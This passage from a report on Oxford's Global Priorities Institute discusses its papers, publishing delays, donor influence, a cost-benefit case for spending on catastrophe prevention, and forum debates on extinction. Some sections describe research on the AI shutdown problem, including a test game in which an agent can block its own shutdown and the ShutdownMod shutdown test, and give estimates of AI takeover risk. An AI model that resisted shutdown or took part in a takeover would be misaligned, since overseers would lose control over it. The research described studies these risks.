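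*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which Patrick Butlin of the institute wrote with Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have significant agency in the near future, and that AI companies should start assessing their systems for signs of consciousness and agency. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist at the institute, and Saad surveyed experts on how digital minds might emerge and spread. Caviola also studied public attitudes, including people's reluctance to harm AI.

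This research complicates the work on shutdown. If a system has interests, training it not to care when it is shut down might protect people at its expense. The agenda includes the questions of whether it would be permissible to create minds that put human welfare above their own and are not free to explore other values, and what the answer would imply for AI safety. Bales addressed this issue in *Against Willing AI Servitude*, and Saad and Adam Bradley described ten conflicts between aligning AI systems and treating them well. Neither paper helps engineers tell whether a given model has interests.

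### Who has used the work

The shutdown research has the clearest record of practical use, mostly by Thornley and his collaborators, who include computer scientists at Imperial College London and the University of Oxford. Their papers appeared at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS in 2025 and ICLR in 2026. The team could retrain Qwen and Llama without an AI lab's help because both are open models.

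Other papers have drawn on the ideas more loosely. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses a game in which an assistant receives a shutdown instruction and can obey it, block it or cause its own shutdown, much like the agent in Thornley's theorem. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a test of whether language-model agents pursue instrumental goals, cites Thornley and a paper by Tarsney on whether artificial agents will seek power by default. These citations are weak evidence of influence, since evaluators could have designed the same test without reading either.

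*ShutdownMod* comes closest to a tool that developers can use. Its code is public, and it can turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test. Biyani and colleagues suggest using it to screen agents before release and to compare ways of making them safer. It doesn't test Thornley's training method, but researchers could use it to compare a model before and after that training, with realistic software tasks instead of small boards and multiple-choice questions.

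## Journal publication and usefulness to decision-makers, 2018–2025

Computer scientists were testing Thornley's shutdown proposal in the same year that a journal published his paper on the problem. Few of the Global Priorities Institute's other papers had people so ready to use them, and most took years to appear in a journal. The institute's staff had chosen to publish in journals, though they worried about how this was shaping their work.

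### The case for journals

In a report on their work from late 2020 to late 2021, staff at the Global Priorities Institute said they had a fairly clear picture of what they wanted to have helped bring about in fifty years' time. They called research their "bread-and-butter product", because outsiders would have little to engage with until the institute had a solid body of good papers.

Slow peer review is tolerable for people who plan fifty years ahead, and it did some good. Referees found the gap in Greaves and MacAskill's examples of duty and challenged Tarsney's credence in vast numbers of digital minds, and both objections appear in print alongside the arguments they weaken. This kind of checking also happens outside journals. An outside critic criticized the numbers in the first draft of the case for strong longtermism before any press had accepted it.

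Vivalt gave a different argument for the academic route in the EA Forum discussion of the Global Priorities Institute's (2024) new agendas. Universities spread their posts across many specialisms, so no single institute can gather everyone who might do this research. But postdoctoral researchers and economics assistants eventually become professors somewhere, and Vivalt, who had just resigned as director, expected most of the institute's long-run influence to come from them. By then researchers elsewhere were doing most of the work, which she saw as a sign that the field had matured. The institute closed eight months later, so any further influence will have to come through its former staff and its papers.

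### How long publication took

The table shows the delay between first draft and journal publication for ten papers, based on the list of publications that the Global Priorities Institute made when it closed. One is Teruji Thomas's *Simulation Expectation*, which argues that each of us is much more likely to be living in a computer simulation than in ordinary reality. The table also includes *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, in which Jacob Barrett and Andreas Schmidt ask whether people who are unsure about morality should want the state to act only in ways that it can justify to every reasonable person.

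| Paper | First public draft | Publication | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Case for Strong Longtermism* | 2019 | 2025, *Essays on Longtermism* | 6 |
| *The Scope of Longtermism* | 2021 | Accepted by the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, not yet out in July 2025 | At least 4 |
| *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* | 2021 | 2024, *Noûs* | 3 |
| *Simulation Expectation* | 2021 | 2024, *Erkenntnis* | 3 |
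| *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* | 2021 | 2024, *Philosophers' Imprint* | 3 |
| *Maximal Cluelessness* | 2019 | 2021, *The Philosophical Quarterly* | 2 |
| *In Defence of Fanaticism* | 2020 | 2022, *Ethics* | 2 |
| *Tough Enough?* | 2020 | 2022, *Synthese* | 2 |
| *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* | 2020 | 2022, *Ethics and Existence* | 2 |
| *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* | 2022 | 2024, *Philosophical Studies* | 2 |

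The dates are accurate only to the year, so any of these delays could be off by several months. A typical paper took two or three years, which is not unusual in philosophy.

The institute's most important paper took the longest to publish, at six years. Greaves and MacAskill had made their main changes by June 2021. By the end of that year, Oxford University Press had accepted the proposal for the volume that would include the paper, and the editors had promises of 33 chapters, 29 of them from authors outside the institute. The book was out by early September 2025, just after the institute closed. At least four of the six years therefore came after Greaves and MacAskill had settled the form of the argument.

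The table makes the institute's publication record look better than it is because it leaves out papers that journals never accepted. A fairer test is to follow one year's papers. The 2021 report lists eight new ones: seven working papers and a chapter for another publisher's book. By July 2025, three of the eight had come out in journals and a fourth was forthcoming. Three were still working papers: Trammell's on how patient and impatient funders interact, Thomas's on the doomsday argument, and one by Mogensen on whether a common view about creating happy and unhappy people implies that extinction would be good. Some of these authors may have stopped submitting their papers or been busy with other things.

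Working papers are free to read, so philosophers could debate them despite the delay. Greaves and MacAskill had answered Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* by 2021, though it was still a working paper when the institute closed. The delay mattered more for readers who don't trust a paper until other experts have reviewed it, such as officials in a finance ministry. The institute wanted journal publication for the sake of these readers, but its central argument went six years without it.

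Some of the most practical material never appeared in a journal. The closing list has 40 items on the ethics of future generations, of which 11 were still working papers and three were technical reports. Newberry, whose population scenarios Greaves and MacAskill used, wrote two of the reports, one estimating how many lives the future holds and the other how cost-effective it is to search for asteroids. A funder would probably want to check those estimates before reading anything about decision theory, but a philosophy journal has little reason to publish them.

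### How the institute judged itself

The institute's staff saw a risk that their research would become too "ivory-tower", following the concerns of mainstream academia at the expense of people making practical decisions in effective altruism. They planned more direct contact between researchers and these decision-makers. They also planned short, readable summaries of the main papers, and these summaries did appear.

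They also admitted that they had no agreed way of measuring progress. They counted papers, but called this a crude indicator because it ignored the papers' quality, their importance to the mission and whether anyone used them. They began to design better measures in 2021 but stopped when the research manager resigned.

The institute's output that year was modest by a simple count of papers. Its researchers produced seven working papers, sent seven papers to top journals and had two accepted. The institute had 15 full-time researchers by the end of the period, so it produced fewer than one working paper for every two of them. That comparison is a little unfair, because four of the 15 had arrived only in autumn 2020 and others a year later, and the acceptances reflect work from when the staff was smaller. Outside authors contributed eight more papers to the institute's series.

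The institute had more success in attracting other researchers. It ran three three-day online workshops, attended by 118 philosophers and 61 economists from outside the institute, 48 of whom gave talks. Another 26 early-career researchers spent four weeks on projects with the institute's staff. By the time it closed, it had held 20 workshops in all, and 14 economics graduates had gone on from its predoctoral programme to places such as Chicago, MIT, Stanford and the London School of Economics.

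These figures partly support Vivalt's argument. They show that strong young economists were willing to spend time on global priorities research and that good universities wanted them afterwards, but not what those economists now study. An economics doctorate often takes six years, as Vivalt said, so most of the fourteen will not have students of their own until the 2030s. In the meantime they need jobs, and to get them they will need to publish work that economics journals accept.

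### What economics journals reward

In *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics* (2022), Ilan Noy, a professor in New Zealand, and his son Shakked Noy, then a doctoral student at MIT, blame those journals' standards for the shortage of useful longtermist research in economics. They take the term "hardness" from the economist George Akerlof, who described a ranking of the sciences with physics at the top and sociology, anthropology and history at the bottom. Economists want to be near the top and judge one another's papers accordingly.

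Because journals prefer hardness, they look for empirical papers with a clean estimate of cause and effect, such as the difference in earnings between villages that did and did not receive a deworming drug. This favours questions for which a large dataset already exists, and therefore certain places and the recent past. In theory papers, journals look for general and technically difficult mathematics, which excludes arguments that nobody can put into equations and arguments whose mathematics would be too simple.

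According to the Noys, useful research on the long-term future would combine expert forecasts, historical narrative, interviews and rough projections, and borrow from several disciplines. Almost none of that would get past a referee at a leading journal. An economist can still do it as a side project, but it won't help her get a job.

Economists affiliated with the institute did publish in the best journals. Jones's paper on how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster growth came out in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, and Maya Eden's paper on discounting came out in *Econometrica* in 2023. Both are formal theory, as the Noys would predict, and their authors already held university posts. Jones's paper fits the Noys' account especially well because a top journal accepted an elegant model with a made-up figure for the danger of AI. A careful survey of what experts think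 that figure is would help a government more, but would be much less likely to appear in the same journal.

The Noys' chapter took three years to come out. Noy and Noy wrote it in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and issued it as a working paper that December. When *Summary thread* (Tremlett, 2025) invited the volume's contributors to introduce their chapters, Shakked Noy used the delay to check the pair's prediction. He found that economists were writing far more about AI, but that most of this work looked backwards or measured short-run effects. He noted some good papers on the long run and an upcoming conference on transformative AI, but saw no sign that the top journals or the people who make hiring decisions had changed. He was judging his own prediction, and he gave an impression rather than a count.

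### Too little social science, or too little AI

In the institute's plans for 2022, staff wrote that a good version of the institute would draw on many more disciplines, and they hoped to build a network that included psychologists, lawyers and historians. They also planned a major project on long-run forecasting, because better forecasts might answer the objection that everyone is clueless about the distant future. Psychology got its own team and agenda, but law and history did not, and the closing list has no section on forecasting. The nearest item is a 2023 working paper on estimating a programme's long-term effects without long-term data.

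In 2021 the institute also finished a year-long trial of research on politics and institutions. One topic it picked out was whether "neglectedness" is a good guide for donors. Effective altruists usually favour causes that few others fund, assuming that the first million pounds does more good than the tenth. The opposite may be true of political change, if a campaign achieves nothing until it passes some threshold of support. A foundation could have used an answer straight away. Barrett and the economist Loren Fryxell were writing a paper on the question in 2021, but the closing list has no paper by the two of them.

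The forum user who complained in 2024 that the new agendas neglected social science wanted to understand how governments and companies make decisions about dangerous technology. For this, the user would have hired historians, political scientists, economists and social psychologists, with psychology making up perhaps 5–20% of the effort. Lucius Caviola, who led the psychology research, agreed that institutions matter but thought that people's beliefs and values still shape how institutions behave. His examples included a study of whether warning about a danger to society harms the reputation of the person who gives the warning. That study bears directly on whether officials speak up, so the objection is mainly that such studies can answer few questions alone.

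Another forum user, Ozzie Gooen, wanted the institute to spend less time on human judgement and more on the judgement of AI systems. He argued that training people to reason better is slow and expensive, whereas AI models were improving quickly and would soon do much of the advising. He gave the example of Amanda Askell, who had left philosophy for machine learning and was shaping the character of Anthropic's model Claude. One career doesn't prove much, and few academic philosophers could follow hers, but the example is awkward for an institute that hoped to reach decision-makers through journals, because her work reached users as soon as Anthropic released a model.

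The closing list does weaken the common complaint that the institute did no empirical work. Between 2023 and 2025, Vivalt and her co-authors published studies of how policymakers change their beliefs and how they weigh formal evidence against local knowledge, and Mattie Toma, an economist at the institute, co-wrote one on how sensitive policymakers are to a programme's effects. These studies treat decision-makers as research subjects and do not estimate how much $1 billion would lower the risk from AI.

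### Whether donors shaped the field

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, thinks money has shaped this research more than journals have. *Letter to a Young Philosopher* (Crary, 2020) names the institute among the Oxford centres that develop and use the ideas of effective altruism. Her talk grew out of a meeting in Miami that February, where animal activists agreed that the movement was damaging their field. Some had lost funding because of its recommendations, and others had changed their programmes for fear of losing it.

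Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, argued that donors who reward whatever is easiest to measure can reshape a whole field, and that people who depend on those donors are afraid to object. Crary's example was the ratings of Animal Charity Evaluators. Eight of the organisations it rated highly in 2019 dealt with farmed animals, of which six worked mainly for better conditions within industrial farming and only two for larger changes to the system. The evaluator said it had more confidence in its estimates of short-term effects.

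Crary later extended the argument to research on the distant future. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she wrote that longtermism succeeded because it suited rich donors, who could set out to save the world without being asked where their money came from. She pointed to the crypto exchange FTX. Its charitable fund, which MacAskill advised, had committed about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism before the company went bankrupt in November 2022. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), she argued that technology billionaires gain intellectual credibility by funding such institutes. She wanted private money kept out of education, and wanted universities to protect the humanities and social sciences that study society in other ways.

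The institutes she cited in her 2026 talk are in Cambridge and the United States, so her charge still needs to be tested against the Oxford one. If its donors were paying for a conclusion, they did not reliably get it. The institute employed Thorstad while he argued that work on existential risk was worth far less than its supporters thought, and Mogensen while he argued that a donor might as well pay for a child to spend a day as Batman's sidekick. Vivalt also said that the institute's funding had never been as concentrated as Open Philanthropy's public records suggest.

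Crary could grant all this, because her main objection is to the method. She thinks people can recognise an injustice only if they know its history and look at it from an engaged point of view, and that it makes no sense to add up all the good in the world from a neutral one. Thorstad and Mogensen may doubt the totals, but they still argue within that framework, so the institute's internal disagreements do little to answer her. She similarly thought that effective altruists' efforts to recruit a wider range of people would achieve little while the framework had no room for what those people believed. The institute admitted in 2021 that its researchers were mostly white men, and it met most of the targets it set for the number of women at its events.

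Some research on the closing list comes closer to her concerns, including a paper by Barrett and Allen Buchanan on social experiments in an unjust world and one by Schmidt and Daan Juijn on economic inequality and the long-term future. But most of the list is as abstract as she says. It is harder to tell whether donors caused this, because the Noys attribute much the same narrowness to what journals accept, and analytic philosophers preferred abstract methods long before effective altruism existed.

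The institute's treatment of AI is a partial test of donor influence, because donors and journals probably wanted different things on this subject. Open Philanthropy was funding research on AI in 2017, so if donors had chosen the institute's topics, AI should have become more prominent. Instead it nearly vanished from the 2020 agenda. Donor control of the programme cannot explain that, but a wish to please philosophy departments could, as could the institute's rule about neglected topics. Donors may have had a subtler influence by deciding which question would get an institute, and Crary is plainly right about that, since no university had set one up without them.

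Crary proposes keeping private money out of education, which would probably have meant no institute at all. She would accept that, since she thinks the institute's central question is confused. Someone who thinks the question makes sense, and that public funders were ignoring it, has a good reason to take the money and publish where the donors cannot control the referees. This is perhaps the best argument for publishing in journals, and it is stronger than the argument that journal papers impress officials.

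### Two papers and their users

In its closing account, the institute lists journals, workshops and placements, but no grant, law or product that one of its papers changed. Its publication list includes a submission to the United Nations on the UN's interim report on governing AI, so its researchers tried to reach a decision-making body.

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* is the best candidate for a paper that changed a real decision. It determined what one team rewarded when training AI agents to be neutral about the length of a run. The example is modest, since Thornley belonged to the team and the decision concerned an experiment, not a product. But without the paper the team would have had no such reward to test, and no one can show a comparable effect for most work on the list.

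*Simulation Expectation* is at the other end of the range of usefulness to decision-makers. Thomas argued that we probably live in a simulation, and warned against assuming that the discovery of many simulations would make this more likely. The question is a respectable one in philosophy, but no foundation or ministry needed an answer to it. It could be connected with a funder's choices, because a simulated world might end whenever its makers lose interest, and that would shrink the future that longtermist grants are supposed to protect. But to use the idea, a funder would have to guess what the makers want, and nobody has any evidence about that.

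Trammell's paper on patient and impatient funders came from the same year's work. He applied his results to the minimum that the law requires some charitable foundations to pay out each year, and to how much a patient donor should be willing to give up to avoid the requirement. Private foundations in the United States generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets annually, so anyone setting one up faces this decision. *Simulation Expectation* came out in *Erkenntnis* in 2024, but Trammell's paper was still a working paper when the institute closed.

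## Effects on how AI risk is prioritised, 2018–2026

When the Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018, few funders made grants for AI safety. By 2026, grantmakers were discussing how to spend billions of dollars that they expected from employees of AI companies. The institute's research could have contributed to this change by persuading funders, people choosing careers, general readers or governments. The timing is evidence against a large effect on funders and people choosing careers. Greaves and MacAskill's 2017 agenda already named AI as a main concern of effective altruists who worked on extinction, so these people had set the priority before the institute existed.

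### Funders, careers and general readers

Beckstead's move from Oxford macrostrategy to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, is good evidence that the longtermist argument mattered there. But he wrote his dissertation in 2013, and Open Philanthropy was already funding AI research before the institute opened.

The institute's own influence is harder to find. Open Philanthropy's record of its October 2023 grants gives no example of a decision that the research had changed. Staff filed the grants under global catastrophic risks, which shows that they thought the research relevant to dangers like AI, but not that AI received a larger share of the money as a result.

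Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also tried to do such research itself, through a team that set priorities among catastrophic risks. After a forum user reported hearing that the team was gone by mid-2025, its last head confirmed that the organisation had closed it. The team had never found "product-market fit". Staff who ran the grant programmes knew their subjects better and had better contacts, and the leadership did not think the team was on track to answer its most important strategic questions. A second team, which investigated broad questions about worldviews, ended in the second half of 2025 because its members left for other jobs. That side of the organisation had little dedicated capacity left for pure research, although the former head said that grantmaking there is close to research in practice.

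The institute had assumed that decision-makers would set better priorities if someone did the underlying research. At Open Philanthropy, the researchers worked in the same organisation as the decision-makers and still could not make themselves useful enough. Philosophers writing for journals would presumably find it harder. But the team may have started too late. Open Philanthropy had decided years earlier to spend heavily on catastrophic risks, and the remaining choices were mostly between particular grants, which depend more on knowledge of machine learning or virology than of population ethics. According to the former head, a separate priorities team works better in global health, where it can study a new literature and build quantitative models.

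The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours already ranked AI among the most pressing problems in 2017. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, because companies could plausibly build it by 2030. The longtermist argument may explain why the organisation was watching AI in the first place, but it can't explain the timing of that decision, because the argument would be much the same if the date were 2090.

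MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which covered both AI takeover and value lock-in, brought longtermism to general readers. In *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), where Effective Altruism Forum users explained their votes in a debate about extinction, the user zdgroff thought that much work on AI risk also improves the future, for reasons MacAskill gives in the book. This is thin evidence that the book influenced how people justify their priorities, since a forum regular who cites it may well have cared about AI before reading it.

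### An argument for governments

There is even less evidence from governments. In 2022, US senators introduced a bill asking the president to set up a committee on global catastrophic risk and report on the dangers, and Congress passed a version in that year's defence bill. The National Science Foundation offered $20 million in grants for AI safety research, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Longtermists welcomed both, but a legislator could support either without any view about the distant future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argued that the case for such policies should not depend on one.

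In 2024 the institute issued a working paper by Thornley, who worked there, and Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy. The paper, a book chapter, identified two faults in the longtermist argument as a guide to public policy. The argument relies on the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, which many voters reject. It would also justify sacrifices that no democracy could sustain. A government that accepted it might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and cut Social Security, medical care and parks to fund these measures. Shulman and Thornley therefore looked for a case that counts only the lives of the present generation.

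They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and took their main figures from Ord. For the next hundred years, he put the existential risk from AI at 10%, the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 3%, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.97 \times 0.95) \approx 17\%.$$

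At a constant rate, that is about 1.85% per decade. Fewer than nine billion people are alive, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in a catastrophe that killed five billion, and a personal risk of about 1.03% per decade. Allowing for people who would die of something else first reduces this to about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The median machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI at 5%, while Carlsmith estimated more than 10% by 2070.

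Shulman and Thornley then listed measures the United States could take, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety and governance. Ten years of these measures would cost about $320 billion, which they rounded up to $400 billion. They judged that the measures would lower the decade's risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand.

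American agencies price such reductions with the value of a statistical life. If people will pay $700 on average to lower their chance of dying by one in 10,000, then 10,000 people will together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That is the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation uses, and its main figure is $11.8 million. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, so the benefit is

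$$330\text{ million} \times 0.00055 \times \$7\text{ million} \approx \$1.27\text{ trillion}.$$

To be cautious, Shulman and Thornley assumed that the government pays the full cost at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate federal regulators use, leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit divided by $400 billion cost |
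|---|---|---|
| Risk falls 0.1 points, $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| The same as the first row, but valuing a year of healthy life at $100,000 | $412 billion | 1.03 |
| Risk falls 0.5 points, $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| Risk falls 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

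Shulman and Thornley thought 0.5 points was the better estimate. If a year of healthy life is valued at $50,000, a figure American medical researchers often cite, the cautious version of the whole package would fail a cost-benefit test, though they believed many individual measures would still pass.

Their estimate of the risk reduction is a judgement, which they supported with an illustration but no data. On the cautious values in the first row, the package breaks even if it lowers risk by about 0.06 percentage points, a thirtieth of the decade's total. That leaves some room for error, but if the total risk is a tenth as high, the same spending would have to remove a third of it to break even.

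About $300 billion of the package's $320 billion is for pandemic measures. Shulman and Thornley noted that the case for these measures doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented events. Economists have estimated that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad happen about once a century, cutting their yearly chance by a fifth, from 1% to 0.8%, is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost.

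AI therefore has to be judged separately. Shulman and Thornley allowed up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, about ten times the rate at which they thought the world was spending. On the cautious values, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade by about one in 65,000. That is 1/700 of the risk implied by Ord's estimate, whereas Greaves and MacAskill guessed that a tenth of the money would remove 1% of the risk. As with Jones's estimates, though, the evidence that spending would achieve even this small reduction is poor.

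### What longtermism adds

Even if present lives justify spending on AI safety, longtermism can change how risks rank. By Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, a nuclear war is much more likely to kill billions of people than to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

| | Chance of a catastrophe that kills billions | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | At least 3% | 3% |
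| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.1% |
| AI's share of the sum | 56% | 76% |

Someone who cares only about deaths in this century already ranks AI as the largest of the three dangers. Accepting longtermism raises AI's share from a little over half to about three quarters, which could move a good deal of money from nuclear to AI projects. The 10% estimate has a larger effect, since it is enough on its own to take someone from ignoring AI to ranking it first.

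Longtermism also supports what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people alive now. Their main example is refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because they save so few lives. But some legal scholars argue that such tests should include what citizens will pay to uphold their moral commitments. The Department of Justice did this when it assessed rules on access for disabled people, counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give $5 a year each for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

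On this account, longtermists should try to persuade their fellow citizens and then ask governments for no more than citizens are willing to pay. Shulman and Thornley thought such persuasion was possible. In one study, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

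Their boldest claim is that such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. The best measures would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway, and later measures have less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends civilisation, so that the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of an outbreak would remove half a percentage point of risk. If a detection network had already halved the chance that an outbreak ends civilisation, they would remove only a quarter of a point.

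Strong longtermists have a reason to resist this, because they value the remaining quarter of a point at an astronomical number of lives. For them, achieving "almost as much" may still mean an enormous loss. Shulman and Thornley argue more convincingly that governments won't adopt the stronger policy, and that voters who suspect longtermists of wanting it may refuse to work with them at all.

Ord's own position shows that the two sides are closer than their labels suggest. In *The Precipice* (2020), he gives reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on the number of future people, including what the present generation owes to those who built civilisation. A voter could accept these reasons and pay more than a cost-benefit test recommends while still rejecting the total view.

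The dispute over longtermism matters much more to a government considering a pause in AI development than to one considering a budget for safety research, because people would give up more for a pause. Safety research costs each person little, and protecting people now alive is reason enough to fund it. But about 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. Someone who counts only people now alive, and expects advanced AI to bring cures soon, may conclude that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about one percentage point, and some people defend a rule of this kind. By Bostrom's formula, a ten-millionth of that reduction would be enough. People who also count the children and grandchildren that the victims of extinction would have had would require a reduction somewhere in between.

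### The Existential Choices debate, March 2025

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate, mostly among people who already took the long term seriously, on whether additional people or donations would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures in which "we" survive. Users marked how strongly they agreed or disagreed with a statement favouring the first. In *Announcing* (Tremlett, 2025), the organiser explained that the word "longtermism" had become rarer on the forum, partly because a movement mainly concerned with extinction could simply say so. He worried that projects to make the future better would disappear from discussion along with the word, just as people were starting to talk about how to govern a world with very advanced AI.

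The answer depended heavily on a footnote, which defined "our" as all intelligent life that originated on Earth. An AI that killed every human and went on to build its own civilisation would therefore count as survival. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted this definition, concluded that work on AI risk is almost entirely about improving futures where "we" survive, and voted against the statement. William Kiely ignored the footnote because it changed the ordinary meaning of the words, and voted for the statement. Two people who wanted more work on AI takeover could thus vote at opposite ends of the line. *Best of*, the closing post, shows the final vote as a picture without totals, but totals would not have shown how many users put AI first.

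Shulman and Thornley's estimate also depends on how many AI catastrophes would kill billions of people. Ord's 10% includes takeovers that most people would survive, and Ryan Greenblatt guessed in a comment on the announcement that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill nearly all humans only about a third of the time. If only a third of the catastrophes in Ord's figure kill billions, AI's contribution falls from 10% to 3.3% per century, and an American's risk of dying in any of the three disasters falls from 1% to about 0.6% per decade. The case for spending still holds at that level. But the value of a statistical life leaves out most of what worries people who fear permanent subjection to AI more than death.

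Many voters favoured work on extinction because they thought the alternative impractical. Buck thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett voted the same way, partly because most moral views recommend preventing extinction, and partly because people a century ago would have planned a future that he would now dislike. On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that everyone has a reason to fear extinction, while few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Charlie Harrison feared that people would treat digital minds as they treat livestock, which could make the future very bad. David Mathers wrote "I genuinely have no idea", and Anthony DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer from an impartial point of view. Greaves and Mogensen had given reasons for this view years earlier.

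The institute's influence is easiest to see in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion whose guests included Mogensen. One participant thought the effects of trying to improve values and institutions would probably fade unless something soon locked them in, and used Thorstad's point that the longtermist case depends on a time of perils. Another thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Both used concepts that the institute's papers had made precise, but neither could settle the question, because it depends on probabilities that the papers don't provide.

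A participant also used the government's value of a life to argue against working on extinction. By that measure, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Society will therefore probably act as the dangers become obvious, but almost nobody will pay to ensure that humanity uses the resources beyond the solar system well. The participant concluded that altruists should work on that problem, because preventing extinction has so many potential supporters.

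Other users doubted that a figure designed for small trade-offs shows what the public would pay to avoid extinction, noting that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. This is a fair objection to treating the figure as a forecast of public spending. It is a weaker objection to Shulman and Thornley, whose package costs about $1,200 per American over ten years and lowers each person's risk by about one in 1,800. That reduction is larger, but not vastly larger, than the one in 10,000 typical of studies of what people will pay.

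jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, thought the whole debate a mistake. Few projects help with only one of the two goals, so settling the question would change little, and arguing in public about trading extinction against other losses would alienate possible allies. Preventing an AI takeover is the obvious example, since it could be the best way both to avoid extinction and to improve the future. The criticism applies less to work on digital minds, which has little effect on extinction but might matter greatly to how good the future is.

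### AI progress and the Long-Term Future Fund

A simpler explanation for AI's rise up the list is that AI improved. Shulman and Thornley reported that the computing power used to train AI models had doubled about every six months since the deep learning boom began. By June 2022, the best results on two of four benchmarks fell outside the 90% confidence intervals that forecasters had given ten months earlier. This progress could worry people who had never heard of longtermism. The institute nearly dropped AI from its 2020 agenda but returned to it in the same years, so its research may have been following events.

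AI progress also made people who worked at AI companies rich, and much of the money that grantmakers were discussing in 2026 was to come from them. Some of them may have joined because of arguments from Oxford, but nobody has counted how many.

Progress in AI does not explain why some people worked on AI risk before it looked urgent. One participant in the forum symposium recalled that the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, had been almost the only places to work on AI takeover or to donate for that purpose. This person had doubted that anyone could make headway, and credited years of foundational research and new organisations with proving that wrong. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute contributed to this early work, which began before the Global Priorities Institute opened.

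The Long-Term Future Fund, which began making grants in 2017, is a test case for these explanations. In 2026 its managers announced that they would close it, and EA Funds, which ran it, opened a Transformative AI Fund under Lowe Lundin. Judging by the names, a longtermist fund seems to have given way to one concerned with AI for its own sake.

The managers said they closed the fund because they had other work they thought more valuable, other grantmakers had set up large AI safety programmes, and some of their favourite grants, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, caused legal trouble for the charity behind the fund. They said they dropped the old name mainly so that a new team would earn its own reputation. These reasons do not amount to a rejection of longtermism, and the closure is weak evidence about what donors believe.

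Before it closed, the fund had a broadly longtermist remit, but in its last few years it concentrated mostly on AI. According to the announcement, AI progress was very fast during this period and other funders were moving in. The fund's managers did not need a new argument about future generations to make this shift, because they could keep the old remit and support the projects that seemed most urgent. This is what one would expect if longtermism had made AI a candidate for funding and later events had determined how much it received.

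Most of the remaining money, up to three quarters, will go to projects that the old fund's managers help to choose. They will do this mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several funders share the cost of grants, and which is expected to give out $15–25 million in its first round. The rest will be the Transformative AI Fund's first money. This new fund supports early-stage projects on the risks and other effects of powerful AI, so researchers whose pandemic prevention work is unrelated to AI, which the old fund covered, will have to apply elsewhere.

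## After the closures, 2024–2026

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024 and its Global Priorities Institute at the end of July 2025. The first closure is well documented and bitterly disputed, but there is hardly any public record of the second. Both institutes had closed by the time the Long-Term Future Fund's managers decided to close the fund.

### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

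In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute complained of "increasing administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute still had money. According to Sandberg, Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant in 2018 was the largest donation in the faculty's history at the time, and the hiring freezes left much of it unspent.

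In its public statement, which Ough reprints, Oxford gave little explanation for the closure. It said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. Bostrom told Ough that the university gave him a more specific reason: it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted him.

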